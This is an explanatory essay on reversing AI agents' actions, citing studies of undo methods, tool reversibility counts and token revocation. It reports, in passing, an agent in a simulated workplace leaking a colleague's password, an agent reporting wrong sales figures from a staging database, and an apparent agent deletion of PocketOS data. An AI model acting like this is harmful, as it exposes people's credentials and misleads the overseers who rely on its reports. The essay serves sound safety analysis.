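Undoing one mistake can cause another if people have kept working in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had a program edit a text file and then tried three ways of reversing the edit. In some tests, another change followed before the reversal. The results were the same for all four versions of the file:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the old copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Remove the agent's edit and merge |
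|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| A change to another paragraph | Erases the later change | Stops | Works |
| A change to the same line | Erases the later change | Stops | Stops |

Where "stops" appears in the table, the file stays unchanged and a person has to sort it out. Databases had the same problem. When the researchers undid the creation of a table by deleting it, they also deleted a row that somebody had added since. In Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

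A company that restores last night's backup at noon recovers what the agent deleted but loses the morning's orders, unless someone saves them first.

Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for undoing an action completely. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent's user must be able to restore it without help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup can satisfy only the first. They classified 536 tools that agents use and labelled 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with the help of AI, he agreed with about half and usually rated the others as harder to undo than they had been labelled.

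The third condition fails most clearly when an agent sends information to someone. After the agent in the simulated workplace sent Mark's password to Mike, deleting the message wouldn't have made Mike forget it. Changing the password would have made the leaked one useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a leaked customer list. Revoking a leaked key doesn't retrieve data that somebody has already copied, and it may not take effect immediately. Railway cancels an ordinary token as soon as its owner deletes it, but an OAuth token can keep working for up to an hour.

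A wrong figure can also cause harm before anyone corrects it. If an agent reads sales from a staging database and reports that a product has sold out, a manager may order 5,000 more. Restoring every table won't cancel the order. PocketOS's data was also recovered too late for the drivers who had already arrived to collect their cars.

Research on agents offers little help with such effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to reverse an agent's changes, and fewer still dealt with payments or deletions in outside systems.

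Some of these actions can wait, and a delay beforehand serves the same purpose as an undo period afterwards. An email program can hold an agent's message for ten minutes, and a bank can hold a payment until the next morning. The sender can cancel either one, but only if somebody finds the mistake in time.
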